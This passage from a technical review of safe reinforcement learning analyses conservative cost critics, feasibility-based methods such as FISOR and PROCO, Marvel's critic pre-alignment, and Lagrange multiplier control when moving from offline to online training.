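The remaining quantity, ε_C, is the largest difference in any state between the true expected cost of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. Nobody can calculate it before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a worst-case value of 2. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the third term is then about 2,800, which is too large to constrain a probability. To bring the bound down to d, the overestimate Δ would have to exceed 28, but they cap the critic's predictions at 1. The true ε_C may be far smaller than 2, so the policies may well be safer than this calculation implies, but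 the theorem doesn't show that they are.

The first assumption also fails. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the 100-draw cap, the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. Failures occurred even with the limit set to zero, and the average failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Over full training runs on five simulated tasks, the method cut failures by up to half compared with earlier approaches. In another test, they put 1,000 transitions, labelled safe or unsafe, into the buffer before training a simulated car. This reduced failures for every method they compared, and most for their own, so even a small amount of labelled data can help in the first episodes.

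### Whether a violation can still be avoided

Feasibility-based methods are designed to recognise states that incur no cost yet but already make a violation certain. For example, a ball may be rolling towards the boundary of its permitted zone too fast to stop in time. These methods come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. They aim for no violations, whereas CPQ allows costs up to a budget.

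Let h(s) be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. The feasibility value of a state under a policy π is the largest h the agent will meet from there on:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_t h(s_t), \qquad V_h^{*}(s) = \min_\pi V_h^{\pi}(s).$$

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) distinguishes V_h^π(s) from V_h^*(s). If V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, policy π avoids every violation when starting from s. If V_h^*(s) ≤ 0, at least one policy does; otherwise, no policy can, and the state is infeasible.

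An algorithm can learn the second quantity with a target in which a maximum replaces the usual sum of costs:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

The discount factor limits how far ahead the learned value can detect an unavoidable violation. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, and the best policy can only delay a violation for t steps. The learned value is then −1 + 2γ^t. With γ = 0.99, it is positive for delays of up to 68 steps. For longer delays it is negative, so the state looks feasible even though a violation is unavoidable.

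Taking the minimum over a′ brings back the problem of unfamiliar actions, because the action with the lowest value may not appear in the logged data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* introduces FISOR, which avoids this by using an asymmetric loss to fit V_h to recorded actions only. At a typical setting, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when V_h is above a recorded action's value as when it is below, so V_h settles near the lowest recorded values. FISOR then maximises reward in feasible states, choosing among actions that keep the state feasible, and minimises the constraint violation in infeasible states.

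Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, combine this idea with a pessimistic cost critic. They score each logged state and action by the largest discounted cost that followed. At their settings, an action counts as unsafe if a cost of 1 occurs within the next 13 steps. They then use an autoencoder to generate more examples that are both unsafe and unfamiliar. They force the average predicted cost of these examples above a threshold and push their predicted reward down. Their proof that safe actions outrank unsafe ones requires a penalty value below the lowest reward the agent could receive, which is stricter than the zero used in CPQ. They report competitive reward on the DSRL logs and better safety than earlier methods.

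However, their score is based on what the logged controllers went on to do, so it marks a position as dangerous if a careless driver crashed from it, even if a careful driver could have avoided the crash. This makes the estimate more pessimistic than true feasibility. The estimate also relies on the log containing crashes.

### Logs with few or no violations

Many real logs contain hardly any constraint violations. An operator who sees a robot about to hit something stops it, so the recording ends in a state that is still safe but would soon have led to a collision. If every recorded cost is zero, a cost critic can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero for every logged action. Then only pessimism about unfamiliar actions stops the policy from continuing past the point where the recordings end.

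In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested offline methods on the DSRL logs for 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks after removing every unsafe transition. They proposed a method called PROCO, which uses a learned model of how the robot moves and a written description of what counts as unsafe to make up for the missing data.

1. PROCO trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five most accurate on held-out data.
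2. A large language model reads a description of the robot's sensors and of the safety rule, and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The instructions ask for some extra caution, so that near misses also count as unsafe.
3. PROCO checks the program against data. It must catch all of 100 real unsafe samples and flag between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.
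4. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates one step of the current policy with some random noise added, and keeps the simulated steps that involve a violation. A step counts as unsafe if any of the five networks predicts an unsafe state.
5. The feasibility critic trains on both the log and these simulated violations. The reward critic and the policy train on the log alone, so that errors in the simulation do not distort the predicted reward.

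In one task the rule was to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The language model's first program used that distance and flagged 2% of the safe log. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and PROCO accepted a third attempt at 0.45 metres. The extra margin adds caution, and it also reduces the number of simulated steps between a doomed state and one labelled unsafe, so prediction errors build up less.

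Xue and colleagues added PROCO to several existing methods, including FISOR, LSPC (the latent-space method of Koirala and colleagues), and CAPS, which proposes several actions at each step and picks a rewarding one that meets the limit. The figures are averages over the 17 tasks.

| Method | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
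|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |
| CPQ | 17.58 | 4.33 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1 | 4 |

The experiment divides costs by 10 and counts a score of 1 or less as safe. An agent can therefore pass with an episode cost of about 10, although the formal problem allows no cost. Cost and reward both still fall by a large amount, but much of the original reward came from behaviour that broke the constraint.

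CPQ had the highest average cost in the table, with and without PROCO. This suggests that pessimism about unfamiliar actions is a poor substitute for examples of actual danger. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CPQ. Xue and colleagues say they set a limit of zero for the methods designed for a cost budget. If they also kept CPQ's published rule, which sets the target for flagged actions at 1.5 times the limit, that target was also zero, and the pressure on those actions would have stopped almost immediately.

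Both the simulation and the checking step reduce cost. Without the learned dynamics model, FISOR with PROCO had an average cost of 1.27 instead of 0.60, and without checks on the generated program it had a cost of 1.45. PROCO therefore depends on the 100 real violations it uses for checking, and a log with none would be a harder test. Simulating five steps ahead instead of one raised the cost to 4.41. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, whose dynamics are harder to predict. Simulated violations also help when the training log contains a few real ones. With a tenth of the original unsafe data restored, FISOR alone had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. When all the unsafe data were available, PROCO improved safety but lowered reward.

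Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO to another method cannot change its classification of a logged state from infeasible to feasible, however poor the simulation. They conclude that PROCO cannot make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. But the theorem covers only estimates, and true cost can still rise. In their tests on the walking robot Walker2d, adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83, and lowered the reward of both.

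More recent work relies less on the critic. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sequence model to generate actions like those in the log, and uses reward and cost critics only to steer it towards high reward and low constraint violation. The paper reports better results than strong earlier methods across all 38 DSRL tasks, but its theory covers only problems with almost no randomness.

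### Safe to act on, but wrong about the order

A pessimistic estimate can keep an agent within its cost limit and still be wrong about which action is better. Suppose the ball is approaching the boundary, the cost limit is 20, and the policy can either brake or steer along the edge. The log contains many examples of braking but none of steering.

| Action | Predicted reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Score at λ = 1, true cost | Score at λ = 1, predicted cost |
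|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 28 |
| Steer | 50 | 6 | 30 | 44 | 20 |

CPQ's gate forbids steering because the predicted cost of steering, 30, is over the limit, and a Lagrangian update at λ = 1 also favors braking. The ball brakes, incurs a cost of 12 and stays within its limit. Neither prediction is below the true cost, so the estimate is pessimistic, as required. But steering has a lower true cost and a higher reward. While the policy stays offline, the mistake only loses reward. Once the agent learns online, the same wrong ranking of the two actions by cost determines the direction of its updates.

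### What the estimate certifies, and for which policy

A cost critic predicts the expected discounted cost of the policy that chooses the next action a′ in its training target. If no prediction is below the true value, and the average prediction at the start of an episode is within the limit, then that policy's expected discounted cost is within the limit too. The first condition is the hard one to establish.

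Xu and colleagues prove that the predicted cost of CPQ's policy is within the limit, and conclude that the policy satisfies the constraint. Their formula for the raised estimates supports this conclusion for a table with exact averages, where the predictions are never too low, but not for a neural network trained on a finite sample. They also do not consider unfamiliar states, because all their training states come from the log, but a policy that combines familiar actions in a new order can still reach a state that no logged controller visited.

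Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, bound the true cost of the learned policy directly. It is at most the cost of the policy that produced the log, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. This bound is too loose to support their conclusion that the learned policy is at least as safe as the logged behaviour. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, but the extra term is already above 1,400 at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. Keeping the term below 5 would take a divergence of about one ten-millionth, which would make the new policy practically a copy of the old one, and so unsafe wherever the logged behaviour is unsafe, as it is in the BallCircle log.

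At best, then, a conservative cost critic certifies the offline policy as it was when training ended, in states like those in the log. Once the policy is updated or random noise is added for exploration, the agent no longer follows the policy that the critic's prediction describes. The optimal feasibility value V_h^* does not depend on the agent's policy, so it remains valid after an update. But it certifies only that some policy could avoid a violation from a given state, and that may not be the policy the agent is running.

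## Why a pretrained cost critic misleads online updates, and how to correct it

SAC-Lag updates the policy in the direction given by its two critics, so an error that only lost reward offline can push the agent over its limit online. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the trouble at the start of online training to critics carried over from offline training. Their method, Marvel, has two parts. Value Pre-Alignment corrects these critics, and the other part controls the Lagrange multiplier.

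### How offline training distorts the critics

Offline algorithms such as CPQ add a penalty to the loss that raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. SAC-Lag has no such penalty, but it starts online training with the pretrained critic's predictions, which are too high by design. Offline training also makes the reward critic's predictions too low for unfamiliar actions.

The second premise is that most logged steps incur no cost. When Chen and colleagues plotted the states of a task, rewards appeared all over the plot, but costs appeared only as isolated points and small clusters. They conclude that the cost critic predicts almost no cost for familiar actions. This prediction is right for the many familiar actions that lead to no cost. It is wrong when an action incurs no immediate cost but leads to cost later, and the critic's targets have not carried that later cost back to the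 action.

Together, the two distortions make the critic underestimate the cost of familiar actions and overestimate the cost of unfamiliar ones. The policy then keeps to the familiar action, as in the earlier example of braking and steering, even when the unfamiliar one would earn more reward at little actual cost.

### Plain warm start fails in both directions

A warm-started agent is not always too cautious, so this explanation is incomplete. The table gives results for six tasks on which Chen and colleagues trained a policy with CPQ and then continued with SAC-Lag, without correcting the critics. The cost limit is 20 throughout, and the online figures are from the end of the first fifth of training.

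| Task | Offline reward | Offline cost | Online reward | Online cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 | 11.0 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 | 39.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| BallRun | 262.0 | 3.0 | 346.3 | 22.1 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| CarRun | 544.0 | 72.0 | 383.9 | 64.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 | 17.0 | 1695.9 | 180.5 |

Only the BallCircle and AntCircle results are consistent with an agent that is reluctant to explore. On the other four tasks the agent was over the cost limit, though on CarRun it had started over the limit. On HalfCheetah it earned 15 times the offline reward by incurring more cost. The CarCircle result is the most informative, because reward fell by 72% while cost rose fivefold. Critics that rank actions wrongly could produce that combination, while excessive caution or trading safety for reward would not.

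Even the BallCircle result fits poorly with the claim that the pretrained cost critic misleads online updates. The cost critic affects the policy only through the term λQ_c, so it has no effect when the multiplier λ is zero, however wrong it is. Chen and colleagues started the multiplier at zero, and the agent's cost then stayed far below the limit. They say in one place that this baseline uses their adaptive multiplier control and in another that it doesn't, but either way the multiplier would stay at or near zero under those conditions. The agent's loss of reward therefore probably came from the reward critic.

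A good starting value for the multiplier isn't enough on its own either. When Chen and colleagues picked one by hand but left the critics uncorrected, performance improved but still fell short of the best results.

### Value Pre-Alignment, step by step

Value Pre-Alignment happens after offline training and before the first online episode. It needs only the log, the offline policy π₀ and the two critics.

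1. It freezes π₀, so that nothing the policy has learned is lost.
2. It draws batches of transitions from the log and moves both critics towards new targets. These leave out the offline penalty and use next actions a′ drawn from π₀.
3. It adds an entropy term to each target, which depends on how random π₀ is in the next state.
4. After a set number of updates, it passes the policy and both critics to SAC-Lag, which begins online learning.

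The loss for the cost critic is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\Big(Q_c(s,a) - c - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat Q_c(s',a') - \alpha_c \log \pi_0(a'|s')\big]\Big)^2\Big],$$

where Q̂_c is a slowly updated copy of the critic and α_c sets the weight of the entropy term. The reward critic's loss has the same form, with r, Q and its own weight α. Apart from the entropy term, this is fitted Q evaluation, a standard way to estimate from logged data how a fixed policy would perform. Running π₀ in the environment would give more direct estimates, but at the price of extra interaction.

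The loss compares predictions with targets only at state–action pairs in the log. If the critic overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar action, the loss does not correct that estimate directly, so it changes only as far as the network generalises from logged actions.

### Whether the entropy term is cautious about cost

Chen and colleagues describe the entropy term's effect on cost in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that pre-alignment produces optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, but in an appendix they call both estimates optimistic. The estimates cannot both be optimistic, because an optimistic estimate is high for reward but low for cost, and the entropy term moves both predictions in the same direction.

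The direction depends on the sign of the policy's entropy, the average of −log π₀(a|s). With a finite list of actions, no probability exceeds 1, so entropy is never negative and the term would raise predicted cost, making the estimate pessimistic. But forces are continuous, so π₀(a|s) is a probability density, which can exceed 1. If the policy picks a force uniformly from an interval 0.1 wide, the density is 10 and the entropy is −log 10, about −2.3.

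Chen and colleagues say that entropy is typically a negative single-digit number in their setting. The entropy term therefore usually lowers both predicted cost and predicted reward, which makes the cost estimates optimistic and the reward estimates pessimistic, the reverse of what their main text describes. The term still raises both predictions for states where the policy is more random, relative to states where it is less random.

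The effect is small in any case. With an entropy of −5 and the published α_c of 0.0005, the term lowers a long-run cost prediction by at most about 0.25, compared with a discounted cost of about 8.7 for a ball that just meets its limit. On BallCircle, final reward was 603.9 with the term and 511.3 without it. A shift this small seems unlikely to explain that gap, especially as Chen and colleagues found that changing the two weights made little difference to the final results. Variation between runs may account for some of the gap.

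### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 bounds the error that remains after K iterations of pre-alignment. For cost, it holds with high probability that

$$\big\|Q_{c,K} - Q_c^{*}\big\|_{\pi_0} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \gamma^K \big\|Q_{c,0} - Q_c^{*}\big\|_{\pi_0}.$$

- Q_{c,0} is the critic at the end of offline training, Q_{c,K} is the critic after K iterations, and Q_c* is the exact solution, the discounted cost of π₀ plus the entropy term.
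- The double bars stand for the root-mean-square error over the states and actions that π₀ visits.
- The quantity ε measures the error of a single fit. It falls as the log grows, and rises if the network cannot represent the targets well.
- The constant C measures how well the log covers the behaviour of π₀.

The second term is the remaining error from the offline critic. With γ = 0.99, 500 iterations reduce it to less than 1% of its starting value. However, each iteration in the proof fits the critic fully to its current targets, which takes far more computation than one update on a batch of 256 transitions.

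Under the coverage assumption, π₀ visits no state–action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the log. If π₀ spends 10% of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.1% of the log, C is at least 100 and the first term grows tenfold. If π₀ does something that never appears in the log, no finite C satisfies the assumption. SAC-style policies give every action some probability, so the assumption, read strictly, requires the log to include every possible action wherever π₀ goes. Chen and colleagues mixed data from a random policy into their logs, so the assumption is more plausible in their experiments than it would be for recordings of careful operators.

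Even with perfect coverage, the guarantee is too weak to use. Assume C = 1, a log of 177,200 transitions, as in BallCircle, and a critic chosen from only 1,100 candidate functions, one of which fits perfectly. At 95% confidence the first term is then about 350, although discounted cost can never exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. (This uses the error formula from the proof. The summary of the result omits a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 here.)

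The theorem also doesn't cover the actions that matter most at the handover, when online learning starts trying actions other than π₀'s. Chen and colleagues write that it suggests better estimates for unfamiliar actions too, but its error measure counts only the actions π₀ takes. In practice, they found that estimates for unfamiliar actions became too optimistic, which they welcome because it encourages exploration. That may be acceptable for reward, but an optimistic estimate of cost is an underestimate. They acknowledge that pre-alignment makes high-cost exploration more likely, which is why they pair it with faster control of the multiplier.

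Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, used the same coverage assumption and a similar bound for problems without a cost limit. In their experiments, however, when they re-evaluated the critic on the log and then updated the policy, performance dropped sharply at the start and did not recover. They attribute this to a mismatch between critic and policy, in which the action with the highest predicted value is not necessarily the one the policy is most likely to choose.

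Luo and colleagues therefore added another step that uses the policy's most likely action as an anchor and lowers any prediction that is too high relative to it. This step relies on a rule in SAC that relates an action's probability to its predicted reward. Under a cost limit, the probability depends on predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, so the same method could align the combined score but could not correct the cost critic separately. Value Pre-Alignment has no equivalent step.

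### Rankings before and after

To check the critics directly, Chen and colleagues chose starting pairs of states and actions, some from the log and others at random. They ran the offline policy ten times from each pair and averaged the results. They then compared these averages with the critics' predictions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if predicted and actual values put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

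| Critic and starting pairs | BallCircle before | BallCircle after | CarRun before | CarRun after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the log | −0.39 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Reward, random | −0.24 | 0.57 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Cost, from the log | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Cost, random | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

The best evidence for the diagnosis is that seven of the eight correlations were negative before pre-alignment, so the inherited critics mostly did worse than chance. All eight improved after pre-alignment, but the cost critic's ranking of random pairs remained weak, and random pairs are closer to what an agent encounters when exploring.

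Chen and colleagues use ranks because they consider the order of predictions more important to a policy update than their size. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) accepts this for reward but not for cost, because underestimated cost can make a policy unsafe even if the order is right. In SAC-Lag, the size of cost differences also matters. In the earlier example of the two pushes, the inward push scores 53 and the outward push 51 at λ = 1. If the critic halves both predicted costs, from 2 to 1 for the inward push and from 9 to 4.5 for the outward one, their order by cost is unchanged, but the outward push now scores 55.5 and the inward push 54.

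The test also compares pairs from different states, whereas a policy update compares actions within one state. A critic could score well by identifying dangerous states and still fail to identify which action leads out of them.

### Correcting only one critic

On BallCircle, Chen and colleagues then varied which critics they corrected. All these runs used adaptive control of the multiplier, and the figures are from the end of training. The offline policy had a reward of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0.

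| Critics corrected | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with entropy term | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both, without entropy term | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Cost critic only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Both, starting from new networks | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Correcting only the cost critic left the agent with less than half of its initial reward, while correcting only the reward critic more than doubled that initial reward and kept cost within the limit. So the inherited reward critic caused most of the poor performance on this task, as the near-zero multiplier had suggested. Correcting the cost critic as well added almost 150 to the reward.

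Correcting the cost critic mattered more for safety on CarRun, where correcting only the reward critic sent cost sharply over the limit. The rank correlations offer a better explanation than Chen and colleagues' claim that the agent neglects cost when its cost estimates are too pessimistic, since pessimism about cost should make it more careful. Before correction, the CarRun cost critic ranked familiar actions largely in reverse, with a correlation of −0.43, so a policy that avoided high predicted cost would have tended towards high actual cost. The correlation for BallCircle was slightly positive.

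The choice of policy that the critics evaluate also matters. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the whole log, trained critics to estimate that policy's reward and cost, and started online learning with those critics. Cost stayed above the limit. They attribute this to unsafe behaviour copied from the log, which adaptive control of the multiplier could not correct.

### Calibrated critics

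Another approach is to limit the distortion during offline training, so there is less to correct afterwards. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied why policies trained with conservative Q-learning often get worse when online learning begins. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the critic's predictions were far below the rewards the policy earned. When online learning started, the predictions jumped and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered only as the predictions reached a realistic scale.

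A proposed explanation for the drop is that the critic undervalues everything the offline policy does. When the agent then tries a worse action, the true reward it observes is higher than the critic's pessimistic predictions for better actions, so the policy switches to the worse action.

In the same way, a critic that overestimates cost can cause a spike in violations. Suppose the cost limit is 20 and the offline policy brakes, which has a true cost of 12 but a predicted cost of 35. Online, the agent tries a new push, and the critic correctly learns that it costs 25. The push now has a lower predicted cost than braking, so the policy switches to it and exceeds the limit.

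Nakamoto and colleagues call a reward critic calibrated if, in every logged state, its average prediction for the policy is at least the true value of some weaker reference policy. They usually choose the policy that produced the log as the reference, because the rewards that followed each logged state give that policy's value directly. They change one line of code in conservative Q-learning so that it stops lowering a prediction once the prediction falls below the reference value. Their method outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

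For cost, the inequality turns round. A calibrated cost critic should predict no more than the cost of a more reckless reference policy μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] \;\le\; V_c^{\mu}(s).$$

In the conservative loss that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, this means replacing the term that raises predictions, −Q_c(s, a), with

$$-\min\big(Q_c(s,a),\; V_c^{\mu}(s)\big),$$

which stops the push once the prediction reaches the reference cost.

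Sparse costs make this version risky. If no logged episode incurred any cost after a given state, the reference cost there is zero, so the term stops raising predictions once they exceed zero. The critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions in that state are then not pessimistic. The reference cost must also be higher than the learned policy's cost, which is plausible for the reckless BallCircle log but not for a log of careful driving. One remedy would be to use the larger of the logged cost and a fixed floor as the reference, though the floor would be one more setting to choose.

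Chen and colleagues compared Marvel with a version of Cal-QL that had adaptive control of the multiplier, on four ball and car tasks. Cal-QL did reasonably well, but Marvel did better. The paper doesn't describe a cap on Cal-QL's cost critic like the one above, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a separately calibrated cost critic would work.

### Starting again with new critics

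A more drastic option is to do without the offline critics. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, do this for problems without a cost limit. Offline, they train only a policy, which imitates the log. Before online learning begins, they warm up a new critic by training it on the log for 10,000 steps, which takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. They let the critic influence the policy during this warm-up, which helped on the harder tasks. Skipping the warm-up sometimes made online learning unstable.

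Li and colleagues tested replacing the inherited critic with a new one, using four algorithms on simulated robot-arm tasks. On one puzzle, one algorithm's success rate rose from under 0.4 to about 0.7, and the gains were also large on a task with three blocks to move. On a second set of tasks, with data recorded from human operators, new critics were mostly no better than inherited ones. Li and colleagues suggest that discarding the critic helps most when its predictions fit the online task badly, but they have no test to identify such cases in advance.

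Chen and colleagues got the opposite result on BallCircle. When they started pre-alignment from randomly initialised critics, the agent finished with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0. In Theorem 1, the starting critic affects only the term that shrinks with γ^K, so inherited and new critics should be equally accurate after enough iterations. The large difference suggests that pre-alignment stopped well before then, and Chen and colleagues mention the limited number of steps. If so, the result shows that new critics need more training, but it doesn't show that inherited ones are better in principle.

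The two procedures differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues' policy imitates the log, so the log covers its behaviour well, and a term in its objective still keeps it close to recorded actions during online learning. They also keep the log in the replay buffer, whereas Marvel trains online only on new transitions. However, keeping the log does not ensure that a policy stays within a cost limit. When Chen and colleagues gave SAC-Lag a buffer that included offline data, cost went well over the limit.

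A new cost critic's early predictions are nearly arbitrary, so the agent cannot rely on them to avoid high-cost actions until the critic has learned from some costly transitions. The resulting mistakes can break the cost limit, whereas in a task without one they only lower the success rate. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) also reports that randomly initialised critics give poor learning signals. It found that critics from earlier online training led to faster improvement than offline critics, even when the policy they came from scored only 12 on a normalised scale. But these critics are not available before a first online run.

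*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the offline critic and adds a new one, trained on the log and a small batch of online data before the policy starts to change. This is attractive for a cost critic. If the frozen offline policy collects the batch, the cost incurred is roughly known (about 11 per episode for the BallCircle policy), and the new critic can learn from real costs. The paper does not test this because it has no cost limit.

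Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, do train new critics under a cost limit, for simulated robotic hands. Before the first update, they collect 500,000 transitions over more than 6,600 episodes of at most 75 steps each. That is over four times as many episodes as Chen and colleagues used for all of their online training on BallCircle. In most of these episodes, an untrained policy takes over from the offline one after a random number of steps, so the agent may incur a lot of cost before learning begins. Their method earned more reward than a plain warm start of the policy and both critics, but it also lets the offline policy choose some of the actions, so the gain may not come from the new critics.

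Even a cost critic that is accurate at the first online episode can become inaccurate later, because the policy it evaluates changes after every update. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute constraint violations in methods that learn from a replay buffer partly to biased estimates of cumulative cost, even when there is no offline stage.

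## Setting the weight on cost when online learning begins

Correcting the critics helps SAC-Lag predict each action's cost more accurately, but the multiplier λ sets how much weight that cost gets. Offline training rarely produces a usable starting value for λ. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an agent may break its limit during learning if the multiplier is too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large. Both handover failures can therefore occur even with accurate critics.

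### A price that depends on its units

At the solution of the constrained problem, the multiplier is the extra reward the agent could earn if the limit rose by one unit. Let R\*(d) be the highest reward possible under a limit d, and λ\* the multiplier at the solution. No policy has a higher Lagrangian than the solution, so for every policy π

$$R(\pi) - \lambda^*\,(C(\pi) - d) \;\le\; R^*(d).$$

The best policy for a slightly looser limit, d + δ, has a cost of at most d + δ. Putting it into the inequality shows that the looser limit adds at most λ\*δ to the reward. The best policy for a tighter limit, d − δ, shows in the same way that tightening the limit loses at least λ\*δ. Together,

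$$\frac{R^*(d+\delta) - R^*(d)}{\delta} \;\le\; \lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{R^*(d) - R^*(d-\delta)}{\delta},$$

and where R\* is smooth, λ\* is its slope. If λ\* is 0.65, raising the limit from 20 to 21 adds about 0.65 to the best achievable reward.

The multiplier weighs cost against reward, so its best value depends on the units of both. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy but makes λ\* ten times larger. The scale of the critics' predictions matters in the same way, because SAC-Lag's policy update uses only those predictions. If a cost critic predicts differences between actions that are a tenth of their true size, the multiplier has to be ten times larger to produce the same behaviour. Value Pre-Alignment changes both critics, so it also changes the multiplier that suits them.

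The right weight on cost also changes as the policy improves. A ball that has barely learned to circle can earn more reward inside its zone, but a skilled one may have to leave the zone to earn more. Stooke and colleagues note that even if the weight happens to start at exactly λ\*, it may not stay there, because each round only partly optimises the policy.

They propose removing the units by multiplying the cost gradient by

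$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla R(\pi) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla C(\pi) \rVert},$$

the ratio of the lengths of the two policy gradients. At a solution where the limit binds, the reward gradient equals λ\* times the cost gradient, so this ratio equals λ\* and the rescaled multiplier should be about 1. In a navigation task, Stooke and colleagues scaled rewards up and down by a factor of 10. Without β, learning differed greatly between the versions, and with it the curves were nearly identical. They suggest 1 as an obvious starting value, though their own runs started at 0. The same ratio might give a warm-started agent its first multiplier, but only if the offline policy is close to the best for its cost and the critics supply accurate gradients.

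### 1500 offline, 0.65 online

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem on BallCircle. Offline training with BEAR-Lag ended with a multiplier of about 1500, while SAC-Lag needed only about 0.65 online. CPQ, their main offline algorithm, has no multiplier to pass on.

They don't trace the origin of the 1500, but *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a likely mechanism. A biased cost estimate can push the multiplier far from its proper value, because the algorithm compares that estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose the offline cost estimate stays 10 units above the limit whatever the policy does. With a step size of 0.001, dual ascent then adds 0.01 to the multiplier per update and reaches 1500 after 150,000 updates. The size of such a multiplier depends more on the length of the training run than on how much weight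 cost should have.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 when online learning begins, with the same step size of 0.001, a cost limit of 20 per episode and three episodes per update. If cost stays at 85, each update adds 0.001 × (85 − 20) = 0.065, so the multiplier reaches 0.65 after 10 updates. By then the agent has run 30 episodes, each 65 over the limit, for a total excess cost of 1,950.

Dual ascent adds up the excess cost from each round and multiplies it by the step size, so the multiplier can't reach 0.65 until the excess totals 650. That total would be the same if cost stayed at 50 or at 150, but a milder violation takes more rounds to reach it. With the step size that Chen and colleagues list, 0.0001, the total would be 19,500.

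Starting the multiplier at 1,500 is worse for learning. Because cost can't fall below zero, dual ascent can lower the multiplier by at most 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 per update, and by less if the cost limit is stricter. Even at zero cost, falling to 0.65 would take about 75,000 updates, or 225,000 episodes. After the 500 rounds of Chen and colleagues' BallCircle run, the multiplier would still be 1,490. At that level, a difference of 0.01 in predicted cost counts as much as about 15 units of predicted reward, so small errors in the cost critic would determine most actions.

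Chen and colleagues corrected the critics, then compared two starting values for the weight under ordinary dual ascent. On BallCircle, starting at 0.65 kept cost under control, while starting at 0 led to large violations and slower learning. They found 0.65, and the corresponding value of 0.5 for CarRun, by trial and error. An engineer who has to run the agent online to find a good starting value will already have caused many of the violations that the value was supposed to prevent.

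### PID control, term by term

Stooke and colleagues treat constrained learning as a control problem, in which the multiplier should hold cost at its limit. Dual ascent adjusts the multiplier using only the accumulated difference between cost and the limit, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, the multiplier slowly falls, and cost rises above the limit again.

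Proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering, adds two faster responses. After measuring a cost C, with C_prev the cost of the round before, the algorithm calculates

$$\Delta = C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\, C - C_{\text{prev}}),$$

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

- The proportional term, K_P Δ, depends on the current error. It raises the multiplier as soon as cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as cost is back below.
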